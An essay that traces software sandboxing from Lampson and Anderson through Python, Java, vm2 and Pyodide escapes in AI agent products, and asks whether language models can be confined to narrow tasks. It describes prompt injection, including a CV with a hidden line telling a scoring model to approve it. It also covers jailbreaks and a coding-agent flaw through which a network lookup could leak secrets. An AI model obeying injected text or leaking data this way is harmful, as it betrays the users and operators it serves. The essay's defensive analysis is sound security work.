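# What the history of software sandboxes teaches about confining AI models to narrow tasks

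## What it means to confine a general-purpose system

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, machines and other resources a program inside it can reach. The need for sandboxes goes back to the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, when people began to run other people's programs alongside data they cared about. Large language models have revived the problem. A language model is a program, fitted to a very large body of text, that continues the text it is given. The same model can translate a letter, write software or answer a customer, so a company that uses it for one narrow job gets all its other abilities as well.

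The older software most like a general-purpose AI model is the interpreter, a program that carries out any valid instructions it receives. The Python runtime, for example, takes a file of instructions and carries them out in order. Many applications include an interpreter so that users can write small scripts, and the developers of these applications have long wanted to limit those scripts to a few useful tasks.

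### Why generality is hard to limit

Suppose a sales program lets its users write a script that adds up the month's orders. The script has to open a file, read values, compare them, store a running total and repeat. None of these operations is specific to sales. The operation that opens the order file can also open a file of passwords, and with enough memory, storing, comparing and repeating can compute anything a computer can. Removing the operations that could do harm would therefore remove the ones the task needs. A pocket calculator doesn't have this problem, because no sequence of key presses will make it open a file.

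The US Air Force ran into this difference early, when it wanted to keep information of several secrecy levels on one machine used by people with different clearances. It commissioned a panel to study the problem. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that existing equipment could support a secure system that only answered database queries, as long as the machine was used for nothing else and users could not turn the query facilities into general programming. If users could write general programs, no available system could be secured against a malicious user. Preventing general programming is hard inside a full programming language. Python's maintainers disabled its *Restricted Execution* framework in version 2.3 because of security holes they could not readily fix.

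### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the subject its name. It describes a program, the customer, that hands data to another program, the service, which someone else owns. Even if the customer blocks all unauthorized access to its files, the service can do harm by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program, but wrong answers at least leave evidence, which leaks usually don't. In the strict sense, the confinement problem is preventing these leaks. The sense that matters for language models is wider and means keeping a program from having any effect outside its job.

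Lampson's list of possible leaks includes obvious ones, such as writing the data to a file that the service's owner can read, and less obvious ones. The service can encode data in the bill it sends, or vary how heavily it loads the machine so that another program can read the slowdowns as a signal. Lampson called paths like this last one covert channels because they were not meant to carry information. Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop all these leaks, but Lampson judged the rule "quite impractical", since even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak. The workable rule is to confine every program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. Some code must always be trusted. Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for all the code that must be correct for a restriction to hold.

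Lampson's note describes confinement as "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone imposes while it runs. Training a language model to stay on its task is an attempt to make that limit intrinsic. The note doesn't rule this out, but Lampson's only remedy for programs that must be trusted to limit themselves was certification, and no such certification exists for a large language model.

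### Least privilege, ambient authority and the reference monitor

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that security engineers still cite. The best known is least privilege, the principle that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage an error can cause and shortens the list of programs to examine when something goes wrong.

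Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles is to deny access by default. An allowlist does this by permitting only the items on it, whereas a blocklist permits everything except the items on it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred allowlists because omissions from them are easier to notice. When a legitimate item is missing from an allowlist, requests for it fail and somebody complains, but an omission from a blocklist leaves a hole that ordinary use may never reveal.

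An allowlist is still only as good as its author's knowledge of what each item can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, a coding agent (a model that acts through tools, here a command line). The product required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but let a simple network test run without it. That test looks up an internet address, and the lookup itself could carry secrets to an attacker, much as the bill could in Lampson's example.

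Least privilege also fails unnoticed where programs receive authority without requesting it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". On a Unix system, a program asks for a file by name and presents no credential. The request succeeds if the account running the program has permission, so a downloaded game can normally read the user's letters.

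Ambient authority produces what security engineers call a confused deputy. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler uses its own authority to overwrite the bills. A capability prevents this because it is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

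To enforce access limits, Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares every access a program attempts with a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, it must check every access, including those the operating system makes on a user's behalf, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson wrote in the second volume that this last requirement amounts to being capable of proof. GCOS III, the operating system of a real product line, fell short of these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The whole operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large for anyone to verify as the monitor.

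The panel was also sceptical of testing systems by attacking them. Hired intruders had broken into every system they were known to have tried, and Anderson observed that a failed attack would have proved little, because the system's security would still be unknown. The same caution applies to a language model that has survived a round of testing.

### In what sense a language model is an interpreter

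A language model splits its input, or prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. It repeats this step to produce a reply, so the prompt affects the whole computation. The same model will produce a translation when given a French paragraph and a request for English, and may produce a program when given a description of a bug. The numbers fixed in training stay the same for both tasks, just as the Python runtime stays the same from one script to the next.

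This comparison has a formal version. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single Transformer (the network design behind most current language models) of fixed size that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The proof doesn't show how close any commercial model comes to this, so it supports the comparison only in principle.

For security, the more important resemblance is in how the input arrives. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and careless websites used to paste a visitor's text straight into a command, so a visitor could type something the database would execute. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text through separate channels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may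 never get such a fix, because inside the model there are no "instructions" and no "data", only a next token to predict. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. This is called prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction.

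Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. They ask for a property weaker than ignoring untrusted text. If two untrusted inputs mean the same thing, the model's control decisions (whether to refuse, whether to call a tool) should be the same for both, however oddly someone has encoded one of them. Their proof that no model of the usual design can guarantee this has three parts:

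- The model turns trusted and untrusted text into vectors in the same space. If an observer has to tell from a vector which kind of text it came from, and both are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two distributions of vectors coincide to 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible observer errs once in a hundred times.
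- Untrusted text feeds into the same internal sums from which the control decisions come.
- Training covers finitely many examples, while the ways of encoding one message are endless, so training cannot certify that the decisions stay the same across all of them.

How much this proves depends on whether the vectors overlap. Single-token vectors certainly do, since the word "the" has the same vector whoever wrote it. But the model's decisions draw on later vectors, which also reflect position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap too. The assumption is plausible, given how often attacks succeed. The result concerns only perfect prevention, however, and does not give a failure rate for any particular model. It also does not apply to designs in which a mechanism outside the model controls tool use.

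Developers can protect a model imperfectly by labeling untrusted text or by training the model to give some sources priority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers delimiters and role labels useful practice but not a hard boundary. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a defense that usually works is a weak guarantee, because an attacker can run an automatic search until it finds one of the exceptions that ordinary users would rarely hit.

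In a jailbreak, the user, rather than a third party, supplies an input that gets a model to do what its developer or operator told or trained it to refuse. Because the user is entitled to give the model instructions, jailbreaks would remain possible even if instructions and data were perfectly separated. They typically rely on carefully crafted wording, but *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) found, in tests of code-writing models, that a plain instruction to write insecure code was enough. Those models were openly downloadable and had light safety training, so the finding may not carry over to the strongest commercial ones.

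### The shop assistant, and two different aims

An online shop might use a general-purpose model as a chat assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds of up to 50 dollars. One customer might ask it to write the code for a programming assignment, and another might ask for a refund of 5,000 dollars. The shop wants the assistant to do neither, and doing either could be described as failing to stick to its job.

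The unwanted code and the unwanted refund call for different remedies. Preventing the code means limiting what the system says or computes, because the output itself is unwanted, and the model composes a program by the same token-by-token prediction it uses to compose a sentence about a late parcel. The refund is an effect of the output. If the model writes "refund 5,000 dollars", no money moves until the shop's payment system acts on the request. Before that happens, a few lines of ordinary code can check whether the amount is more than 50 dollars.

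Achieving one aim does not achieve the other. A model that never strays from the subject of orders could still pay out a 5,000-dollar refund, since refunds are on topic, and a strict refund check would not stop the model from writing code for strangers at the shop's expense. Allowlists work better for actions than for language, because the shop can write a short list of permitted actions but nobody can list every permitted sentence. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases instead, because an attacker can always find another wording. Scoping, which means making a model answer requests within its assigned task and reject all others, requires a judgement about meaning. For example, a customer who wants last year's orders totalled is on task, but a request for a formula to total them is a borderline case.

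The distinction between what the assistant says and what it affects is sometimes unclear. A written promise of 5,000 dollars doesn't transfer any money, but it may leave the shop in a dispute. And if the assistant can look up every customer's address, it could leak one in a reply.

### Trained or architectural restriction

The shop could write the 50-dollar limit into the prompt or train the model to respect it. Either would be a trained restriction, which exists only in how the model tends to respond. The shop could instead have the payment system reject larger amounts. That would be an architectural restriction, which components outside the model enforce whatever the model outputs.

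If the assistant's payment account can refund any sum and the 50-dollar limit appears only in the prompt, the assistant holds ambient authority over the shop's money. Coding agents commonly work under similar conditions today. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked in current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, and found 11 with equivalent protection and 65 missing. In one experiment, the agent's file tool refused a write, but the same write succeeded through the command line, so the check did not cover every access. The paper concludes that rules written in the prompt meet none of Anderson's three demands. That seems true of the shop's limit as well, because the model can request a larger refund anyway, a later message may persuade it to ignore the limit, and nobody can examine the whole network to show that the limit always works.

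Several recent papers conclude that a model's limits should be enforced from outside the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that training cannot give deterministic guarantees about who may authorize what unless something outside the token stream keeps an unforgeable record of where each piece of text came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats a possibly hostile program, so that security never depends only on the model's good behaviour.

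The same paper identifies the main difficulty with this approach. Least privilege requires someone to know what the job needs, but an agent's job often arrives as a loose request in ordinary language and changes along the way. The shop assistant is an easy case because its job is fixed. The paper also covers only actions, not what a model says. There is an obvious place outside the model to limit the 5,000-dollar refund, but no equally obvious place to limit the customer's code. It is an open question whether, and how reliably, training can hold a general model to a subset of its behaviour, or whether that limit must also come from something built around the model.

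## Restricting a language from inside its own runtime

An application that runs its users' scripts often runs them in its own process, the unit of memory and permissions that an operating system gives to one running program. The operating system then gives the scripts the same permissions as the application, so any limit that applies only to the scripts has to come from the language runtime they share. Python's developers tried hiding dangerous features from untrusted code, and Java's developers tried having the runtime check which code was using them, but both eventually gave up.

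### Python's padded cell

Python's Restricted Execution framework had two modules, rexec and Bastion. rexec ran a script in what Python's documentation calls a "padded cell", with its own table of built-in functions, which programs can use without loading anything. The trusted application chose what went into the table. It could, for example, replace the function that opens files with a read-only version of the same name. A script written for ordinary Python would then run unchanged until it tried to write a file. Bastion gave the script limited access to individual objects belonging to the application. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used both modules to run small programs from web pages.

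If code had a table of built-in functions other than the standard one, the Python interpreter ran it in a restricted mode. This mode also withheld a few attributes, such as the one that leads from a function to the variables around it. Withholding them mattered because Python normally lets a program inspect almost everything in its surroundings. Programmers call this ability introspection, and debuggers and testing tools depend on it.

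The Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* gives an example of how introspection defeats hiding. An application might hide the function that opens files but give the script one file that is already open. In the Python of that time, the script could look up the open file's type and use it to open any other file. The script could no longer call the hidden function by name, but the function was still in memory and the script could reach it through the open file. To hide it properly, a developer has to find and cut every path to it from every object the script can reach, and each additional object the application hands over brings more connections to check.

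rexec's authors had cut the paths they knew about. Then Python's developers redesigned its types, in a change known as new-style classes, and this opened more. Guido van Rossum (2009), Python's creator, recalled that exploits posted by a developer named Samuele Pedroni had finished rexec off.

Van Rossum was writing because a developer known as Tav wanted to revive restricted mode. Tav believed that only three attributes still leaked, and offered a six-line patch. Benjamin Peterson, a core developer, doubted that the maintainers should commit themselves to such guards while the language kept changing. Pedroni raised a different problem. A confined script often has to call trusted code, and Python objects can misreport their type or redefine equality, so the trusted code has to treat everything it receives as suspect. Van Rossum still favoured the experiment, partly because Tav meant to run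 it on Google's App Engine, whose outer sandbox would limit any damage.

### pysandbox, 2010 to 2013

Tav challenged the core developers to break the resulting sandbox, and they quickly did. Victor Stinner, one of the core developers, still thought the idea was worth saving and spent three years on it. Stinner (2013) describes the outcome in *The pysandbox project is broken*.

pysandbox ran the untrusted script in a new, empty namespace (the set of names a piece of code can use). According to Stinner (2011), in *Python jails*, an allowlist governed the built-in functions and a blocklist governed the attributes of objects. Stinner published version 1.0 in June 2010 and, as Stinner later told the other developers, hoped to put pysandbox into CPython, the standard Python interpreter, once it was safe and stable. A chat bot on a French Python channel used it to run whatever code visitors typed.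 Most of the visitors who used the bot were looking for a way out.

Three months after the release, somebody found that a script could tamper with pysandbox's own protections by altering the table of built-in functions. The table was a dictionary, Python's ordinary lookup structure. Stinner wanted to replace it with a custom type, but CPython's C code took a shortcut that worked only with a real dictionary. Instead, Stinner blocked common operations for removing entries from dictionaries. A different dictionary method could also alter the table, so Stinner blocked that too.

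Seven months later, Stinner changed pysandbox again. He removed its time limit, which did not work on long calculations written in C, and blocked an attribute to avoid a bug that crashed the interpreter. On Python 2.5, he had to unblock it because of a different bug.

In autumn 2013, participants in a public security challenge found two holes in pysandbox in less than a day. One was in the function that compiles source code. When source code contains a mistake, Python prints the faulty line, and a script could use these error messages to read files anywhere on the disk. The other was in the record Python keeps of an error, which a script could follow back through the chain of function calls to the application's own variables.

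Stinner patched both, but saw the compiler hole as proof that nobody could put a sandbox inside CPython. pysandbox already blocked the functions whose job is to open files, but Stinner hadn't listed the compiler, which read files as a side effect of producing a helpful message. One bug may not prove that a sandbox is impossible, but it shows how much someone writing a blocklist would have to know, since any function in the interpreter may touch a file while doing something else. Two directories of the Python 3.4 source alone contained more than 126,000 lines of C, all of it part of the trusted computing base. Anderson's panel had rejected GCOS III as a reference monitor partly because nobody could verify a system of roughly that size.

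The patches also stopped legitimate scripts from deleting dictionary entries, and error reports worked badly. Stinner had started on a version that ran the script in a separate process, which made it much easier to limit memory and time, but the application then had to convert an entire object to a stream of data to pass it to the script. The protections depended on one another, so a developer couldn't safely switch off just one to regain a blocked feature. Stinner concluded that pysandbox was no use for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)". Several companies had wanted to run it on their websites, and Tismer (2013), another developer in the thread, had been about to use it in production before noticing its flaws.

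Nick Coghlan, also a core developer, described the general difficulty in a 2014 reply to the thread van Rossum started. A sandbox that denies everything is fairly easy to build but of little use. It is hard to "allow these activities, but no others", because people can often turn one kind of access into another. The online shop likewise wants its chat assistant to do certain tasks and no others.

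Stinner himself advised putting the whole Python process inside a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The warning at the top of his *pysandbox* page reads "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite!"

### Whether patching is enough

Josiah Carlson explained the failure differently, in a message that Coghlan (2013) quoted in the pysandbox thread. Carlson thought the mistake was to start from a complete Python and block parts of it, which meant blocking new escapes one after another as they were found. The alternative Carlson proposed was to decide first what was safe and expose only that, through stand-in objects that pass each request to a trusted process. Carlson expected anyone who followed this advice to more or less end up writing a new Python runtime.

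Three years later, Jon Ribbens tried something closer to Carlson's approach. In *Challenge*, Ribbens (2016) invited the core developers to break a sandbox that relied mainly on allowlists and withheld ten built-in functions, including those for opening files and loading modules. Ribbens wanted to know whether the approach was basically sound or fundamentally unworkable. Maciej Fijalkowski, a developer of the alternative Python interpreter PyPy, was among those who thought it unworkable. Fijalkowski (2016) recalled telling Stinner the same thing, without success, when pysandbox began.

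The developers broke Ribbens's sandbox almost at once. Ribbens patched it, and they broke it again. Steven D'Aprano (2016) then defended it in *Challenge*, arguing that people find holes in every security product, including those from Apple and the Linux kernel's developers, and that the makers then fix them. "That's how security works," he wrote. It seemed unfair to him to hold one volunteer to a higher standard.

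Stinner had pointed out that Python's text strings alone rest on about 20,000 lines of C, any of which might compromise the sandbox. D'Aprano also had an answer to this: a script can call only strings' 44 ordinary methods, not arbitrary lines of C. If a method returns only true or false, it doesn't matter what the C code touches while it runs. Ribbens could therefore audit 44 methods instead of 20,000 lines.

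This is the best argument on the patching side because it identifies what a reviewer has to check, but it has two gaps. First, David Wilson, whom Ribbens (2016) quotes in the thread, replied that for a determined attacker almost any crash is a chance to take control of the system, and a bug in the C code can cause a crash whatever the method is supposed to return. Second, the return value can also mislead a reviewer. Within a few minutes, Stinner had found a string method that produces only text but looks up an object's hidden attributes to do so. That was not a complete escape, but a helper function in Python's standard library provided one. The helper acted as a confused deputy, fetching hidden attributes with the real lookup function, which Ribbens had withheld from the script (Stinner, 2016).

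Fijalkowski (2016) rejected the idea that enough rounds of breaking and patching would produce a secure sandbox. Ribbens (2016) denied having assumed this and said the experiment was meant to test the design. He said that the blocklist of names had not needed extending so far, and that an allowlist leaves only a limited number of holes to fix. When Chris Angelico asked for proof that nobody could escape, Ribbens asked whether anyone could prove this of the JavaScript sandboxes in web browsers (quoted in Angelico, 2016).

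Nobody could provide that proof, so its absence can't be the whole objection. Patching works when the holes are few, new versions of the language don't add more, and the fixes leave the language useful. The Python sandboxes did badly on all three. People broke them quickly, which suggests that the holes were not rare. In *Security test of embedded Python*, Angelico (2011) announced a server that ran visitors' Python scripts, and someone took it over within half an hour.

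What an attacker meets after the escape matters more. In a message that Fijalkowski (2013) quotes in the pysandbox thread, Coghlan called a sandbox inside the language "at best, a first line of defence" against naive attacks. Engineers who build operating-system sandboxes expect attackers to get through eventually, so they put another barrier behind the first. D'Aprano's argument justifies experimenting with a sandbox like Ribbens's, but not relying on it alone.

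### How Java checked permissions

In the same message, Coghlan mentioned the long list of vulnerabilities in Java's sandbox, which had far more money and staff behind it. Browsers in the 1990s could download small Java programs, called applets, and run them inside a web page. Java's Security Manager, which dates from the language's first version, kept applets from reading the user's files. Java 1.0 had only eight library packages, so its developers could add a check before every sensitive operation.

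*JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), a formal proposal for changing Java, describes how the scheme grew. At first, local code could do anything, while downloaded code could do very little. Java 1.2 replaced this with least privilege, under which the Security Manager trusted no application code by default and users granted specific permissions to specific code.

The check worked on the call stack, the list of functions that have started and not yet finished, each called by the one before it. Take an applet that calls a library function for loading pictures, which in turn calls the function that opens a file:

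1. When the runtime loads a class (a unit of Java code), it attaches a set of permissions that depends on where the class came from. Java's own library classes get every permission.
2. Before opening the file, the file function calls the Security Manager.
3. The Security Manager goes through the call stack and checks the permissions of each class on it. The picture library has permission to read files, but the applet does not.
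4. Because one caller lacks the permission, the Security Manager raises an error and the file stays closed.

The rule defends against confused deputies. In the compiler example, the user's code would be on the stack and lack permission to write to the billing file.

Applied without exception, though, this rule would block harmless work. Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486* gives the example of a program that asks for the local time. The time library has to read a time-zone file, which the program may not have permission to read. Java therefore let a library class mark an operation as privileged, and the Security Manager then ignored the callers beyond that class. By marking an operation this way, the library's author was in effect promising that no caller could misuse it.

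By the end, over 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and over 1,200 had to raise their own. A missing check or a carelessly raised permission in any of them could open a hole in the sandbox. Cappos, Dadgar and colleagues explain in *Retaining Sandbox Containment Despite Bugs in Privileged Memory-Safe Code* that standard libraries are hard to secure because they often need low-level operations that the sandbox forbids to applications. Existing designs put all of this code into a single large trusted computing base. Java's scheme also depended on one private variable that recorded which Security Manager was in charge, and an attacker who cleared it could stop the checks.

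### Ten years of Java exploits

*An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, 2016) examined how attackers had got past these checks. The researchers collected 87 published exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), ran each one, discarded those that didn't work and merged the duplicates, which left 61. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three leaked information and two made the system unavailable.

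They then stripped each exploit down to its essential steps and grouped the steps into nine weaknesses. Most exploits combined several.

| Weakness | Exploits using it, of 61 | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted classes | 32 | Uses internal library classes that are off limits to applications |
| Loading of arbitrary classes | 31 | Gets the runtime to load classes it should refuse |
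| Definition of privileged classes | 31 | Gets the runtime to accept the attacker's own code as fully trusted |
| Reflection | 28 | Uses Java's form of introspection to reach private parts of the library |
| Confused deputies | 22 | Gets a trusted class to make a call on the attacker's behalf |
| Caller sensitivity | 22 | Exploits methods that look only at their immediate caller |
| Method handles | 21 | Uses a newer form of introspection with different rules |
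| Serialization and type confusion | 9 | Rebuilds stored objects in forbidden states, or passes one type off as another |
| Privileged code execution | 7 | Runs code in such a way that every permission check succeeds |

Caller sensitivity is the most instructive of these. Some library methods skipped the check of the full call stack if their immediate caller was a trusted class. An attacker therefore needed only a library class that would pass a call along. Programmers who wrote such a class had no reason to think it dangerous, since they had not requested any special privileges. Holzinger and colleagues estimated that changing or replacing these methods would have disabled 22 of the 61 exploits. Only four exploits abused library code that had explicitly raised its privileges. The comparison suggests that authority is easier to control when a programmer has to request it, although the researchers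 wanted more evidence before drawing that conclusion. The comparison also fits Miller, Yee and Shapiro's argument against ambient authority.

Java protected restricted classes somewhat as capabilities, the alternative that Miller and colleagues preferred, in that any code holding a reference to one could use it without a further check. More than half the exploits used restricted classes this way, and Holzinger and colleagues recommended ordinary permission checks instead. The figures don't necessarily count against capabilities, though, because code is supposed to get a capability only from someone who hands it over. Java relied on references staying where the library had put them, but attackers could get them through introspection or from a library class that leaked them. The number of restricted packages rose from four in Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8.

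The study is also relevant to D'Aprano's defense of patching. Java's makers issued patches for years, but often closed only the reported hole, so attackers could swap one part of an exploit for a similar one. One exploit written for a 2013 version of Java 7 still worked, with minor changes, on a much later version of Java 8. A redesign would have helped more, but not with everything, since 28 of the 61 exploits needed only a single step, usually an isolated bug that had little in common with the others.

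These counts describe published exploits, not attacks on users, though Fraunhofer IEM, one of the institutes behind the study, named Java as the leading route of attack for cybercriminals in 2013 and 2014. More than half of the original 87 exploits came from one research company, Security Explorations, so the shares partly reflect what that company chose to look for.

### Why Java dropped the Security Manager

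Java's developers deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17, in 2021, warning users that it would be removed. They did so partly because of the exploits, but also because browsers had stopped running applets, so the original threat had mostly gone. The Security Manager also could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list.

Mullan mostly discusses how few people used the Security Manager. A developer who wanted to limit only which files an application could read still had to grant every other permission it needed, and few developers knew what all those permissions were. Because the check covered every caller, an application had to hold the permissions of each library it used, even if its own code never needed them. It was easiest to grant everything. The checks also slowed programs down, so Java left the Security Manager off by default.

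Unlike Stinner's users, who had lost features with each patch, Java's users could keep theirs if they wrote a correct and complete list of permissions, but most could not or did not. Mullan mentions that some permissions also let a program perform a series of safe operations whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission.

JDK 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager. Mullan and Buckley report that few applications had ever turned it on and that most of those granted all permissions to their code. Yet every change to the affected library methods needed a security review, and the Security Manager had about 4,000 tests. Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, hypervisors and operating-system controls, which restrict a Java program from outside as they would any other program.

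Some people had depended on Java's Security Manager. In *New candidate JEP*, Bateman (2024) replies to Lothar Kimmeringer, who had found no good replacement for controlling whether code could shut down the application or start other programs. Operating-system features would tie the application to one system, and Kimmeringer's team had chosen Java twenty years earlier to avoid that. Bateman suggests a tool that rewrites the relevant calls as the program loads. In *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, Buckley (2024) replies to Loïc Mathieu, who wanted to mark a block of code that runs a plugin and, only within that block, forbid starting new processes or accessing files outside one folder.

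Mullan and Buckley say that Java's developers built and tested several replacements for intercepting calls, but dropped them because users wanted too many different things and nobody was willing to maintain an open-ended set of interception points indefinitely. The objectors have still lost the ability to give a plugin less power than the application around it. An operating-system sandbox encloses the whole process, so it can't do this unless the developer first moves the plugin into its own process. The Security Manager's finer control was useful against a careless plugin that shut the application down by mistake. The 56 complete bypasses suggest that it offered much less protection against a hostile plugin than it appeared to.

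### vm2

Developers who use Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, have often wanted to do what Stinner attempted. The *vm2* page on npm, a registry where JavaScript developers share code, describes vm2 as a library that runs untrusted code "securely in a single process with your code side by side". The library filters what passes between the untrusted code and the application's objects.

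For eight years nobody published a security advisory about vm2. Semgrep's *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript* (2023) recounts that eight then appeared within a year, nearly all of them for escapes, and that the maintainers discontinued the project. In a notice on npm, they told users not to use vm2 in production. The earlier lack of advisories is better evidence that researchers had hardly examined the library than that it was safe.

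vm2 has since come back. In January 2026 heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reported a new critical escape, through a gap in the filtering of certain callback functions, along with an update to close it. More followed in May. The escape in OSV's *GHSA-ffh4-j6h5-pg66* (2026), a public vulnerability record, required a recent version of Node.js with a new way of handling errors from WebAssembly, a low-level code format. vm2's authors could hardly have filtered a feature that did not yet exist, and Peterson had predicted this kind of failure for Python in 2009. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026) records another flaw from that month, through which a script could alter basic objects that it shared with the application.

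Snyk's *vm2* page, an undated automated assessment by a security company, rates the project's maintenance as healthy and lists no known security issues. On 17 August 2026, OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) recorded another escape, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let a script run any command on the host.

The description of vm2 version 3.11.2, in a copy at Pkg Stats' *vm2*, begins with a security disclaimer. According to SecDim's *Coming Soon* (2026), the maintainers now say that new escapes are likely and that nobody should use vm2 as the only protection, which is close to Coghlan's "first line of defence". Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* says they plan to keep fixing escapes as they appear, and compares the work to whack-a-mole, as Carlson did in 2013.

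### Python sandboxes in AI products

AI agents have given in-language sandboxes a new use. Many agents write and run short programs, for instance to add up a column of figures. Prompt injection can influence these programs, so developers have to treat them as untrusted even when the user is honest.

Tokarev and Pearl (2026), of the security company Cyera, report in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* escapes from seven products, three of them built to run code for AI models and agents. All seven products used Pyodide, a version of CPython that runs as WebAssembly inside a JavaScript program. Developers can add Pyodide with a few lines of code and need no separate service. The products typically blocked a list of dangerous Python modules before running a script.

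In each case the blocklist left out a standard module for calling code written in C. A script could use this module to reach functions that Pyodide's underlying software provides for running JavaScript, and so escape from Python into the host program. The script used functions that the host had supplied, without breaking WebAssembly's memory protection. The blocklist covered only the better-known routes on the Python side. Stinner's compiler hole had the same cause, an incomplete list of the functions that could reach the outside. Tokarev and Pearl add that scripts may recover blocked modules through introspection, and that closing one such route doesn't show that others are closed.

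| Product | Use | Severity, of 10 | Response, according to Cyera |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | AI agents that write Python | 8.3 | Removed the Pyodide option |
| Terrarium (Cohere) | Running model-written code | 9.3 | Archived the project with this hole unpatched |
| langchain-sandbox | Running code for AI applications | none assigned | Archived the project |
| n8n | Workflow automation | 9.9 | Moved Python into an external runner |
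| Grist | Spreadsheets | 9.1 | Moved the sandbox to a more restrictive host |
| stlite | Desktop and web apps | none assigned | Left isolation to whoever deploys it |
| cibuildwheel | Building and testing Python packages | none assigned | Left isolation to whoever deploys it |

The severity scores don't show how many users were at risk. Pyodide was an optional setting in smolagents, an agent library from the AI company Hugging Face. Terrarium's makers intended it to run inside a container, so an escaped script would have had only the container's permissions. stlite does not normally run strangers' code, so the main danger was that someone might distribute a malicious app.

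An escaped script's access depended on the JavaScript host. Four of the products ran Pyodide in Node.js, where an escaped script could generally do whatever the Node.js process could. smolagents used Deno, which grants access to files, networks and other programs only on request. Deno could have served as the second barrier Coghlan recommended, but smolagents gave it permission to start other programs because agents needed this to use their tools.

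Grist Labs had once used a stronger arrangement, a tool of its own that ran Python in a sandbox at the operating-system level, according to a 2017 note on the Python Wiki. In December 2025, Grist responded to the escape by moving its formula sandbox to Deno with restricted permissions. According to Cyera, none of the seven makers responded by trying to complete the blocklist.

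## Languages built with less power

Some developers have taken the approach Josiah Carlson recommended for Python. They start with a language in which a script can do almost nothing to its surroundings, then add the operations the job needs. For a language model, the closest equivalent would be training it to have fewer abilities from the start.

### Subsets of existing languages

A developer who wants to keep a familiar language can define a safe subset of it and reject any script that uses features outside that subset. RestrictedPython, which comes from the web application server Zope, does this for Python. Before a script runs, it checks the source and rejects names that begin with an underscore, because Python keeps most of its introspection behind such names. It also replaces each attribute lookup with a call to a guard function, which can block the lookup.

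The application's developer has to supply the guards. RestrictedPython's documentation warns that compiling a script this way is not sufficient, since the script could still call every library. Its *README.rst* says that the package is "not a sandbox system", and *Policies & builtins* describes it as raw material for a policy that someone else must write. Code in the subset also still runs on the full CPython interpreter. In 2023 the maintainers fixed an escape through Python's string-formatting methods, which look up attributes themselves and so bypassed the guards. Stinner had found the same kind of method in Ribbens's sandbox seven years earlier.

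Web pages have a similar problem with advertisements and other small programs, called widgets, that they load from other companies. The browser gives a widget's JavaScript the same privileges as the page's own code. Google's Caja and Yahoo's ADsafe each had a checker that rejected widgets outside a subset of JavaScript and a library of wrapper objects that stood between the widget and the page. Caja also rewrote widgets to insert further checks, so developers could write what looked like ordinary JavaScript, while ADsafe's users had to insert the checks themselves.

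An outside team that reviewed Caja's code found it "hard to review", because no document listed the properties that had to hold and where the code enforced them. Google has since retired Caja. ADsafe's library was much smaller, at 1,800 lines, but it still contained about 50 assertions, 40 type tests and 60 calls to the browser's page functions.

### What a proof found in ADsafe

Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues, in *ADsafety* (2011), replaced most of the human review with a proof. ADsafe's author told them what the system was meant to guarantee:

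- Widgets cannot load new code while running.
- Widgets cannot affect the page outside their own part of it.
- Widgets cannot obtain direct references to page elements.
- Widgets on the same page cannot communicate.

The researchers defined a type, Widget, that covers every value a widget should ever hold, such as numbers, text, and objects without certain dangerous fields. The type excludes page elements. They then used a type checker to confirm that each of the library's functions returns only Widget values when given only Widget values. A widget that starts with only Widget values can therefore never obtain a page element. This argument covers all possible widgets, which testing could not do. The check took 20 seconds, so a developer could repeat it after every change.

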